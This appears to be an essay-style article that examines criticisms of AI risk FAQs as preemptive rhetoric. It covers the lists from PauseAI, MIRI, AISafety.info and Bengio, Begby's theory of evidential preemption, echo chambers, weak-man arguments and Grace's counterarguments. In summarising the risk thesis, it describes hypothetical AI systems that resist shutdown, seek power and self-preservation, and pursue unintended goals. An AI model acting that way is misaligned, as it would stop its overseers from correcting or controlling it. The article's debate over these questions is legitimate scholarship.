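# Critiques of AI risk FAQs as preemptive rhetoric and dogma formation

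## What AI risk FAQs are and what critics say is wrong with them

An AI risk FAQ is a published list of questions or objections about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, each with a prepared reply. Campaign groups, research institutes and individual writers have published such lists since at least 2015, under names such as "FAQ", "common questions" or "online resources". Supporters can reuse the replies whenever the same objection comes up. The publishers consider the lists a service to newcomers, but critics see them as a way to dismiss doubts without addressing them.

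### The risk thesis

All the lists defend some version of the risk thesis, the claim that advanced AI could, or in stronger versions will, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument begins with the several companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. Engineers train modern AI on data rather than programming it line by line, and they have no reliable method for controlling which goals it ends up with. A system that was more capable than its makers and pursued a goal they had not intended would have reason to stop them from switching it off, and it might succeed.

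Some versions of the thesis are much stronger than others. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* qualifies every step with "may" or "could". Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states it without qualification. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he writes of the companies racing towards superintelligence, "If they get there, everyone dies."

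Estimates of the risk vary just as widely. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, reports in its *FAQ* that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%, and it concedes that selection bias may skew the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes twice, has put the risk both at 10% within twenty years and at more than 50%. He gave no timeframe for the larger figure, so the two need not conflict.

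Some of this spread comes from lumping several uncertain events together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pulls them apart. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
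- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)), where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true. A reader who puts A, B and C at one half and D at 80% gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Raising D to 99% lowers the result to less than half a percent. Two people who agree about everything the AI companies are doing can therefore reach very different estimates because one of them trusts the defences.

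### From Usenet to AI

Catechisms and Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica* used the question-and-answer form long before FAQs did. The FAQ began as a way to save labour on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the web, and on associated mailing lists. Hersch's *FAQs about FAQs* (1998) traces it to Mary Ann Horton (Mark Horton in older histories), who regularly posted answers to eighteen questions. These included what "foobar" means and what "unix" stands for, according to Living Internet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) History*.

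The next was Eugene Miya of NASA, who was following a mailing list about space in 1982 and, by Hersch's account, grew tired of "dumb answers" to recurring questions. Miya objected as much to people who gave careless, contradictory answers as to people who asked without looking anything up. Miya's monthly posts, which began in 1983, included the addresses of NASA centres and some basic references.

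Unlike questions of that kind, disputes have no settled answers. For these, Miya (2010), in *FAQ on FAQs*, advises summarising all the arguments, then challenging people to add more rational points on each side. Miya insists that FAQs "should not limit speech", but also looks forward to regulars being able to say, once the summary exists: "Arguments? See the FAQ. Let's move on to other things." Both sides of the dispute over AI risk FAQs could cite this advice. In the early 1990s, Usenet users were posting FAQs to talk.origins, a newsgroup for arguing about evolution and creationism, and by 1995 the collection had its own archive.

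Hersch also admits that many FAQs, including his own, could more accurately be called "Not So Frequently Asked Questions, But Things I Wanted To Share", a joke he borrowed from a colleague. An FAQ can therefore list "frequently asked" objections that nobody has raised.

FAQs came to AI risk through open letters. In October 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) explained who had conceived the institute's letter on AI research and which systems it concerned. When the institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, it published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which it described as a live document that it would update as questions came in. By then, other writers were using FAQs to defend the AI risk thesis itself rather than to explain a letter.

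### The main lists

The best-known early example is *Superintelligence FAQ*, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published on the forum LessWrong on 20 September 2016. Its numbered questions nest up to four levels deep, and its explanations are loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander told readers that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether existing ones were better. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports how five texts, including a draft of the FAQ, affected readers.

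A list of objections partly reflects what people doubted when it was written, and after ten years parts of Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* are outdated. One question assumes that AIs are not as smart as rats, and Alexander's reply grants that no AI can pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. An editor's note in the current version points out that GPT-4 outscored 89% of people on the SAT and the bar exam, and GPT-4 is itself long out of date.

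AISafety.info is a much bigger project, started under the name Stampy by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. At its soft launch in October 2023, it had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. It also has a chatbot. The team wanted a single resource for every audience that would introduce the basic ideas, address objections and bring people into research or other useful work. The editors' stated policy is to inform readers about extinction risk without pushing a particular remedy. Some of the site's questions come from monthly forum threads titled *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, where the organisers invited people to ask whatever they had felt too foolish to ask, without searching first. Usenet users, by contrast, had been expected to read the FAQ before asking a question.

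The IABIED supplement is the set of online questions and answers that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. It has a page for each chapter, and MIRI credits its communications team with assembling it. The supplement is part of a change of direction at MIRI, which worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and has since "pivoted to raising an alarm", as MIRI (2025) puts it in a fundraising appeal. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against reading the supplement from end to end, because they mean it for readers with a particular question or objection that the book had no room for. One entry in *Resources for Chapter 12* responds to the complaint that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so some risk is unavoidable. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on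 law and security, noted these "extensive online resources to address objections" but still judged the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thought it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Campaigners' FAQs are shorter. PauseAI's has seventeen questions, many of them about PauseAI itself, including who its members are, who pays them and why they protest. PauseAI keeps its rebuttals of sceptics on a separate page. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, puts six "common questions and answers" near the end of *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, after the argument that the risk is real, a list of famous signatories to a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and an invitation to take action in under two minutes.

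### One entry taken apart

PauseAI's FAQ includes the question "Is a Pause even possible?" PauseAI chose that wording, which gives no reason for the doubt. The same five words have to cover both readers who think governments could never detect a secret training run and readers who think no politician would dare to act.

PauseAI's four-sentence reply begins by denying that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities) is inevitable. It then says that AGI requires very expensive engineers, an unrestricted supply chain for extremely complex hardware, and a public that lets companies gamble with its future. PauseAI leaves the reader to infer that taking away any one of these would stop the work. The argument is sensible as far as it goes, because it shows that there are things to withhold. Whether rival governments would agree to withhold them, and catch those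 who cheat, is a harder question, and PauseAI provides a link for more on feasibility. Its entire reply to the question of whether a pause could backfire is that it has addressed these concerns in a linked article.

The entry ends with the reply, and the list includes no rejoinders from objectors. A reader who finds the reply beside the point can write to PauseAI, but later visitors will not learn that anyone was dissatisfied.

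In an ordinary argument, unlike in an FAQ, the objector can respond to the answer. In the comments under Alexander's call for volunteers, for example, one reader of an AI risk essay objected that a machine bent on turning the universe into paperclips, a stock thought experiment in the field, could hardly count as intelligent. Another commenter answered that such a machine would spend most of its effort on commerce, psychology and politics, as means to its end. The objector found this helpful, but then asked why anyone would build a superintelligence to make paperclips when an efficient automated factory would do the job better. This was a new objection, prompted by the answer to the first. An FAQ writer has to guess such an objection in advance or leave it out.

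FAQ authors do try to anticipate objections. Alexander uses nested questions to do this. After he argues that an AI might improve itself at an exploding rate, his questioner asks whether this is "just following an exponential trend line off a cliff", and he starts his reply by conceding that it might be. Bengio gives the sceptic whole paragraphs and says he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry, but he writes the sceptic's lines as well as his own.

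A few publishers accept outside input. In *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team asked readers to point out oversights in the answers and explained that each answer has an edit button leading to a document open to comments. Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers to submit questions. In both cases, the publisher decides what to publish.

### Informing, persuading and training

Much of the disagreement about these lists arises because a single page can inform, persuade and recruit. PauseAI informs readers by reporting the spread of expert estimates and warning about selection bias. A few lines later, it tries to persuade them by asking them to imagine boarding an aeroplane whose engineers see a 14% chance of a crash. By the last entry, it is recruiting them, with suggestions that range from posting flyers to joining a local group. Recruits who have read the whole list also have an answer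 ready when someone asks about China.

Some guides are devoted to that last use, training supporters to argue. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* supplies sample lines, including one for sceptics. A forum guide, *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, starts with preparatory exercises, such as finding out why proposals for controlling superintelligence would fail, and then gives a three-step method for private conversations. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, takes a different approach in *How to discuss AI Risks*, which advises people to "give context, not scripts", listen first and admit what they do not know.

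The standard for judging a reply depends on its purpose. If PauseAI only wanted to inform people about its funding, accuracy would be enough. A reply meant to change someone's mind on a disputed question also has to address the best counterargument, which it can omit even if every fact in it is correct. When hundreds of supporters memorize a reply with that omission, they repeat it too.

### The charges and the defence

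Critics make four complaints about AI risk FAQs. First, they say that presenting an objection with its rebuttal weakens it before readers hear it from someone who believes it. Second, they say the FAQs answer weak versions of objections and skip the strong ones. Third, they say the replies, taken together, leave no observation that could count against the thesis. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this complaint in the title of "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Fourth, they say a community with an answer to every doubt ends up with a dogma. Newport makes a similar point in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, saying that in certain AI safety circles the coming of superintelligence has become "an article of faith". Defenders reply that the same questions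 come up year after year, and that writing down a careful answer once is efficient and courteous.

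## The charge that naming objections in advance protects readers from them

When critics say that AI risk FAQs protect readers from objections, they mean roughly that readers dismiss an objection once they remember seeing an answer to it. For example, a newcomer might read in an FAQ that some people consider superintelligence too far off to worry about, followed by the author's reasons for disagreeing. When a computer scientist raises the same objection a few months later, the newcomer remembers the FAQ's answer and stops listening, and so never hears the scientist's version, which may be better than the one in the FAQ.

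### Begby's account of preemption

Endre Begby's epistemology paper *Evidential Preemption* (2021) gives the fullest account of how naming objections in advance could protect readers from them. Evidential preemption means telling people that others will make a contrary claim, so that the claim carries less weight when they hear it. Begby's formula is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p", where q is the contrary claim. Butzer's *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024) repeats an example Begby took from the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly. In 2015, O'Reilly told an audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, and then gave automation and the cost of doing business as the real causes.

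Speakers do this because they will not be there when the audience hears the other side. They could refute q in full, but that takes time and commits them to claims that others can check. Mentioning q takes much less time and commits them to much less. Begby points out that they don't even have to go on record as denying it. A 2021 announcement from Begby's university, also titled *Evidential Preemption*, describes the tactic as undercutting opposing views "without offering an additional argument, evidence or proof".

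Begby distinguishes two ways of preempting an opposing claim. In neutralization, the speaker implies that the case for the claim has already been considered and found inadequate, as in "You'll hear that we can always switch a dangerous AI off, but we can't." In source discrediting, the speaker gives hearers a reason to distrust whoever makes the claim, for example by adding that the people who say this own shares in AI companies.

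Begby denies that a sensible hearer should ignore such warnings and judge q on its merits, which makes the charge more serious than a complaint about gullible readers. Begby holds that whoever has good reason to believe a speaker also has good reason to trust how the speaker has weighed the evidence. For example, a patient who accepts a doctor's word that a lump is harmless also trusts that the doctor has considered the relevant evidence. If the doctor adds that some websites will describe lumps like this one as cancerous, the patient can hardly accept the diagnosis but reject the warning, since both rest on the same trust. If Begby is right, even careful readers can end up protected from an objection without making any mistake.

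The tactic has honest uses too. Banks warn customers that callers will pose as bank staff and ask for a PIN, and a customer who gets such a call is right to hang up without hearing the caller's reasons. Begby considers preemption an important tool for guiding people with limited knowledge through complicated evidence. The exploitative version, which Begby calls "epistemic grooming", uses the same means. So a critic of AI risk FAQs has to show more than that the FAQs warn readers about objections.

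### The same point in numbers

Begby also argues the point with Bayesian probability, the standard theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Let p be the risk thesis, and let q be the event of hearing a well-informed engineer dismiss it. A reader gives p a probability of 0.5. The reader thinks there is a 0.2 chance of hearing such a dismissal if p is true and a 0.8 chance if p is false. When the dismissal comes, the reader's belief in p should become:

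(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

Now suppose that a trusted speaker has already persuaded the reader that engineers will dismiss the thesis whether or not it is true. The chance of hearing q is then 0.8 either way:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

The engineer speaks, and the reader's belief does not move.

Begby explains this by surprise. Other things being equal, unexpected evidence moves belief more than expected evidence, and a warning makes q expected. But how far belief moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if a thesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. In the first calculation the ratio was 0.2 to 0.8, or one quarter. If a warning raises the two probabilities to 0.24 and 0.96, the reader expects q more than before (0.6 overall, up from 0.5), but the ratio is still one quarter,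 and belief still falls to 0.2.

A speaker who wants to neutralize q therefore has to convince people that they would hear it just as often if p were true. Saying "You will hear q" is not enough, because the speaker also has to explain why people would say q if p were true. An FAQ author can do this by arguing that the facts behind the objection are compatible with the risk thesis, or by saying something about the objectors, for instance that they are frightened or have money at stake. Readers can check an argument about the facts for themselves, but they usually have to take the author's word about objectors' motives.

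### Echo chambers and the polarization paradox

A whole community can rely on preemption. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, perhaps by accident, because they get their news from like-minded friends. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders all the time but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to missing information can therefore help people in a bubble, but it doesn't help people in an echo chamber and may make matters worse.

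Nguyen illustrates why with an invented cult. The leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that these ghosts will call the group a cult. When outsiders do call it a cult, the leader's prediction comes true, so the members trust the leader more. Nguyen credits Begby with analyzing this mechanism and says he has found some version of it in every plausible real echo chamber he has come across.

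In Bayesian terms, the leader has pushed the likelihood ratio above one. If members think the chance of hearing a denial is 0.9 if the ghosts exist and 0.6 if they do not, a denial raises their belief in the ghosts from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6. Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that placed a child trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread concluded that he was a paid actor.

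The structure of an echo chamber is harder to condemn than the Pizzagate forum, which few philosophers would defend. Nguyen concedes that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have been wise to distrust most of the people around them. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that building an echo chamber may be a person's best defence against misinformation. Van Oosterum's survey of the philosophical work, *Echo Chambers in Social Epistemology*, separates the question of what echo chambers are from the question of what, if anything, is wrong with them.

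The difficulty is sharper in the polarization paradox, which descends from an older puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In that puzzle, if I know that a shop closes at six, then any evidence that it closes at five is misleading. I should ignore misleading evidence, so I should ignore a sign on the door that says five, which is absurd. The usual answer is that once I have seen the sign, I no longer know that the shop closes at six, so I no longer have a reason to ignore the sign.

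That answer fails for someone who has heard a warning. If a friend who works in the shop has told me that pranksters keep putting up false signs, I can read the sign and reasonably keep my earlier belief. Likewise, if a believer has good grounds to distrust every source of evidence against p, it looks rational for that person to ignore all contrary evidence. Someone in the opposite camp who has heard the opposite warning can reason the same way. Two sensible people could then share everything they know and still be right to dismiss each other, only because they heard different warnings first.

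Each of the three possible responses has a problem. The first is to give distrusted evidence a little weight, so that enough of it eventually adds up, but the time on a stopped clock deserves no weight however often one looks at it. The second is to accept the conclusion. That seems right for the bank customer and the PIN, but much less right for two political camps, each with its own warnings, and it would mean that some disagreements could end only if one side stopped being rational. The third is to look for a flaw in the reasoning, but the obvious candidate, which worked against the shop sign, has already failed here.

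The paradox applies less to AI risk FAQs than it first appears to, because its first premise requires the believer to have good reason to distrust every source of contrary evidence. A warning that company engineers have a financial incentive to stay calm gives no reason to distrust a retired academic who makes the same objection with no money at stake. The warning is also a factual claim that can turn out to be false. A reader who learns that a supposedly bought sceptic has never taken money from the industry has grounds to reconsider both the sceptic and the person who gave the warning.

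### Whether the warning itself does anything

Butzer accepts that preemption works as rhetoric but denies that it gives anyone a reason to ignore later evidence. He asks what a hearer should think at the moment of the warning. In his example, you ask a stranger the time, and the stranger replies that it is 2 pm but that other people may say it is 4 pm. You should trust the stranger less than if they had simply said 2 pm, because you have learned that people disagree about something that should be obvious.

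Begby anticipated this kind of case. Nobody has a motive to mislead you about the time, so the warning lacks a plausible back story. He expects preemption to work best where people already see each other as opponents, and the AI debate fits that description. In a survey of specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) describes the online argument as beginning to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

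Butzer therefore moves to a subject that already provokes plenty of antagonism, the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. In one case, a passer-by says that others will defend the decision but that the Court was wrong, because it should have respected precedent. The hearer has no reason to think the passer-by knows any constitutional law. If the next person in the street defends the decision, it would be absurd to ignore them because the passer-by predicted it. In another case, a professor of constitutional law says the same words. The hearer can then reasonably disregard much of the later disagreement from television pundits or people in a bar, but could do so without the warning too, because the professor knows more than they do. If an equally eminent professor disagrees, the first professor's warning doesn't make it reasonable to ignore the second.

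Suppose the first professor's word raises the hearer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and equally weighty opposing testimony from a second professor would bring it back to 0.5. If the first professor warns that such a colleague disagrees, and the hearer believes the warning, the hearer's belief should drop to 0.5 at once. Meeting the colleague later then changes nothing, as Begby predicted, but only because the hearer has already lowered the belief. If the person who disagrees is instead a man in a bar, whose word would lower the belief only from 0.9 to about 0.86, his disagreement has that same small effect with or without a warning. In Butzer's view, prior trust explains every case in which preemption seems to work, and the warning "merely shifts the time" at which the hearer takes the disagreement into account.

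Butzer describes a different argument by which the philosopher Thomas Kelly had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2024. In Kelly's example, Smith and Jones are experts on the same subject, each ready to preempt the other, and you toss a coin to decide whom to see first. If the first to speak could neutralize the second, the coin would determine what it was reasonable for you to believe, which Kelly considers close to a refutation of the theory. He holds that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what the evidence as a whole supports.

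Begby conceded the coin-toss case, and that preemption adds nothing when the hearer already knows which expert is better. He was less willing to accept the principle, and had a "hunch" that order can matter when some of the evidence is about the reliability of other evidence. He also pointed out that the tactic can work after the objection has come up, with a remark like "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?!" His main defence was a third kind of case, in which you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones, who seems sincere. Smith tells you that p, and that Jones, who will say otherwise, is unreliable. Begby thinks that because of this warning, you don't have to lower your confidence in p when Jones disagrees, as you otherwise might have had to.

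Butzer replies that the news that Jones disagrees should count against p as soon as Smith delivers it, though perhaps only a little. This gives him the stronger argument about neutralization, where a speaker merely says "p, but Jones will tell you q". His reply is weaker against the case Begby described, in which Smith also says that Jones is unreliable. If you are right to trust Smith, this second piece of testimony gives you some new reason to doubt Jones, whether or not it is true. Butzer sets source discrediting aside at the start of his paper, so his argument largely doesn't address it.

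Butzer signs off with a joke, assuring readers of Begby that "any defense he mounts for the rational force of evidential preemption will fail".

### Where the charge applies to AI risk FAQs

If readers' prior trust in the author accounts for most of an FAQ's effect, that effect depends heavily on who is reading. Many of these lists are meant for newcomers, who have little reason to trust the author and see them rather like Butzer's passer-by. Newcomers may even become less convinced after reading objections they hadn't thought of. Committed supporters are closer to O'Reilly's regular audience. They already trust the author, so a line or two may settle an objection for them. The charge is therefore more serious for people who memorize stock replies than for those who come across them in a search.

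Authors can also weaken their own position by naming a formidable opponent. Bengio introduces his replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* by mentioning numerous debates, many of them with "my friend Yann LeCun", whose views on some of the issues are very different from his own. Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The introduction gives readers no reason to ignore LeCun, and a reader who cannot judge the technical arguments, like Butzer's hearer with two professors, should become less sure on learning that LeCun and Bengio disagree.

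Most FAQ entries also give reasons, which bare preemption lacks. One page of the IABIED supplement is titled *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such questions "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave", and that one has to look at the technology to find out whether it is dangerous. They add that researchers with "zero corporate incentives", themselves included, gave warnings years before the companies existed.

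Readers can test both points. The first is right about arguments that readers can follow, since a greedy person can make a sound argument. It is less convincing where readers have to rely on expert opinion, such as the probability estimates and lists of signatories that campaigners like to cite, because the experts' motives matter there. The second point relies on this, since the absence of corporate incentives would be irrelevant if motives never mattered. It is still a proper reply, and someone who finds it inadequate can say exactly where.

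PauseAI's answer to "Can a Pause backfire and make things worse?" is much closer to Begby's formula, because it only refers readers to a linked article. The article may contain a good argument, but readers who don't follow the link learn only that the objection exists and that PauseAI has dealt with it. This is almost exactly what Begby defines as neutralization. The objection is also serious, because if a pause could make things worse, PauseAI's central demand might be a mistake.

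Six months after reading even a detailed reply to an objection, a reader may remember that there was an answer but not what it was. Psychologists could study how often this happens through inoculation experiments, which expose people to a weakened argument along with its refutation.

Writers can begin by describing the other side without preempting it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, open their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares with the sentence "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." This is the first half of Begby's formula, coming from the sceptical side, but the three then argue with their critics' book.

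Linking to real opponents makes it even harder to shield readers from objections, because readers can see the objections in the words of people who hold them. Besides that essay, 80,000 Hours links to Joe Carlsmith's and Will MacAskill's critiques of the book. In Nguyen's terms, a publisher who does this isn't creating a bubble, since readers can easily reach the dissenters, or an echo chamber, as long as the publisher treats the dissenters as worth reading.

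### Explaining doubters by their motives

Source discrediting is the part of Begby's theory that best withstands Butzer's criticism. A writer can do it politely by explaining why opponents cannot see the truth instead of calling them liars. PauseAI does this on a page separate from its FAQ. *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes most people's first response to the subject as "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief", and adds that the fear often "only sets in after a long time of thinking about it".

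This is reasonable advice for campaigners. PauseAI wants its supporters to be more empathetic as well as more convincing, and people do sometimes push frightening ideas away. But the advice also lets supporters conclude that anyone who remains calm has not thought about the risk for long enough. They can conclude this about an engineer with twenty years' experience as easily as about a distracted teenager, and if they do, they will not find out what the engineer knows.

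The LessWrong post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* shows how a writer can treat an objection as a psychological symptom. (X-risks are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its future.) In one story, an invented sceptic called Dario considers it "way speculative" to be highly confident that AGI will want to destroy us. He asks a believer, Claude, for concrete scenarios. Claude's answers are vague and rely on general ideas, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and Dario is not convinced. The post's diagnosis is that "in order to believe, Dario needs vision", meaning something vivid instead of abstract principles.

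Yet Dario asked a fair question and got a poor answer. He may want a concrete mechanism because of a quirk of his imagination, or he may be making the ordinary demand that someone who predicts a catastrophe explain how it would happen. The post's title classifies his doubt as psychological in advance. One commenter planned a further post along the lines of "people don't believe in x-risk because rationality isn't rational".

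Some believers take more care. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* is a conversation between Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety. They discuss the motives of people on their own side as well as those of people who dismiss the risk. They state at the outset that they are both "AI doomers" and that this makes them prone to notice coping mechanisms and wishful thinking. Knowing this, a reader can discount what follows.

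Explanations by self-interest are also common. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the IABIED supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why people build a technology that could kill everyone. One suggestion is that "perhaps they'll accrue extra power and fame by being on the winning team". They immediately call this sort of explanation "somewhat overdoing things", and say they mention it mainly for readers who believe the world runs on such incentives. The passage is about people who build AI, some of whom accept that it is dangerous, so it is not quite a reply to doubters. But a reader could easily extend it to any doubter who works at an AI company, and is more likely to remember the suggestion than the reservation.

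Bengio refers to "the efforts of powerful lobbies" against regulation in the same paragraph in which he calls LeCun a friend. Companies do lobby against rules that would cost them money, and it is legitimate to say so. Lobbying is relevant to how much to trust a company's assurances about its own products, but not to whether LeCun's arguments are sound.

Sceptics treat believers in much the same way. Newport likens the expectation of superintelligence to religious doctrine when he calls it "an article of faith". Anyone who accepts that description has a reason to discount the next AI safety researcher before hearing the researcher's argument. The questions in PauseAI's FAQ suggest that its members often hear their concerns explained away, whether by fear ("Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?") or by the companies' interests ("Are AI companies pushing the existential risk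 narrative to manipulate us?"). Someone who accepts the sceptics' explanations and someone who accepts PauseAI's could each dismiss the other as soon as they met, which would be a small example of the polarization paradox.

Researchers can also ask doubters for their reasons. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then examined the reasons given by those who disagreed. The most common, mentioned by 36% of them, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. People do not always know their own motives, so some of these answers may be rationalisations, as may some of the believers' reasons. But to answer somebody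 who ranks climate change above AI, an FAQ author still has to compare the two.

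## The charge that FAQs answer weak versions of objections

Even an FAQ author who takes objections at face value has to choose which version of each one to answer. Critics say that AI risk FAQs answer the weak versions and leave readers thinking that the stronger ones add nothing. For example, an FAQ might answer the casual claim that computers only do what people tell them to do, but not a researcher's related argument, which takes several pages and is much harder to refute.

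### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a misdescription of a position that makes it easier to refute. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). Philo says that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its expensive and stressful job interviews. Sophia answers that abandoning the system completely, which nobody had proposed, would hardly be desirable.

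A weak man is a real but poor version of a position that someone refutes as if no better version existed. Talisse and Aikin (2006) identified it as a new form of the straw man fallacy in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. The arguer defeats the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent's case. Aikin and Casey illustrate this with local food. Its advocates say it depends less on petroleum-based fertilizer, travels shorter distances and supports local farms. A critic replies that the savings in transport fuel are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. The critic may be right about the fuel, but has not answered the other arguments.

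Refuting a weak man can mislead readers even if every sentence of the refutation is true, because readers take the arguments they see as a sample of the arguments that exist. Suppose a reader thinks that either half of the sceptics' arguments are sound or none are, and then reads an FAQ that refutes six of them. If the author had drawn those six at random from a large pool, all six would fail one time in 64 with half the arguments sound, and every time with none sound. The likelihood ratio would be 64 to 1 in favour of none being sound. But if the author chose six that were easy to refute, all six would fail either way, and the reader would learn nothing about the rest.

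Readers cannot easily tell whether an FAQ has answered an objection or a weaker version of it. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what the correct representation would be. Newcomers are the least likely to know this.

### PauseAI's sceptics and Katja Grace

PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* sets out six objections and answers each in a few sentences. Under "AI cannot have goals or autonomy", sceptics say that AI systems "just optimize goals we give them" and that self-directed behaviour is a myth. PauseAI replies that complex systems may develop autonomy and goals of their own, especially self-preservation, as "AI drives theory" predicts. It adds that an AI without autonomy would still be dangerous in the wrong hands. It also says that AIs have already shown power-seeking behaviour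 that nobody trained into them, and links to one case.

PauseAI names no sceptics, but the objection it describes is one that sceptics do raise. Its page summarises a survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which quotes a writer who says that AI systems don't truly think but "optimize a given problem" in line with human intentions. The objection is therefore not what Aikin and Casey call a hollow man, an invented position that a writer attributes to vague opponents.

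*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) presents a stronger version of the objection. In it, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument for the risk thesis. She begins with the kind of system for which the argument works, a utility maximizer, which always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of value. For many such measures, a maximizer has reason to control anything that could affect the score, so it comes into conflict with everyone else. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could in principle both be satisfied with red cubes, but they become competitors if either project might fail for lack of energy.

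Grace then points out that no physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems are at best "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to pursue it. She imagines a range of them, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

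Her objection rests on what she calls "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely but behave even less like maximizers than people do. One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", that together tidy a house. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and it would not tend to make itself pursue tidiness more consistently unless somebody had built in reflexes that led it to think about self-improvement.

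Grace thinks people might buy such a system even though a maximizer could do more. People want AI to have goals so that it can work out the strategy as well as carry it out. But if maximizers are as hard to direct safely as believers in the risk thesis say, they will also cause smaller problems for their owners, who then have a reason to choose something less agentic. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour more agency than would be best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

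She also considers the argument that an inconsistent system would notice its inconsistencies and correct them until it became a maximizer. She accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it reliably produces a maximizer. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

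Grace disputes how single-mindedly AI systems would pursue their goals. PauseAI does not discuss this, so its reply doesn't affect her argument. She never claims that AI cannot have goals or act by itself. In one of her imagined futures, AI systems make strategic plans and forecast business trends, but each is only "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable".

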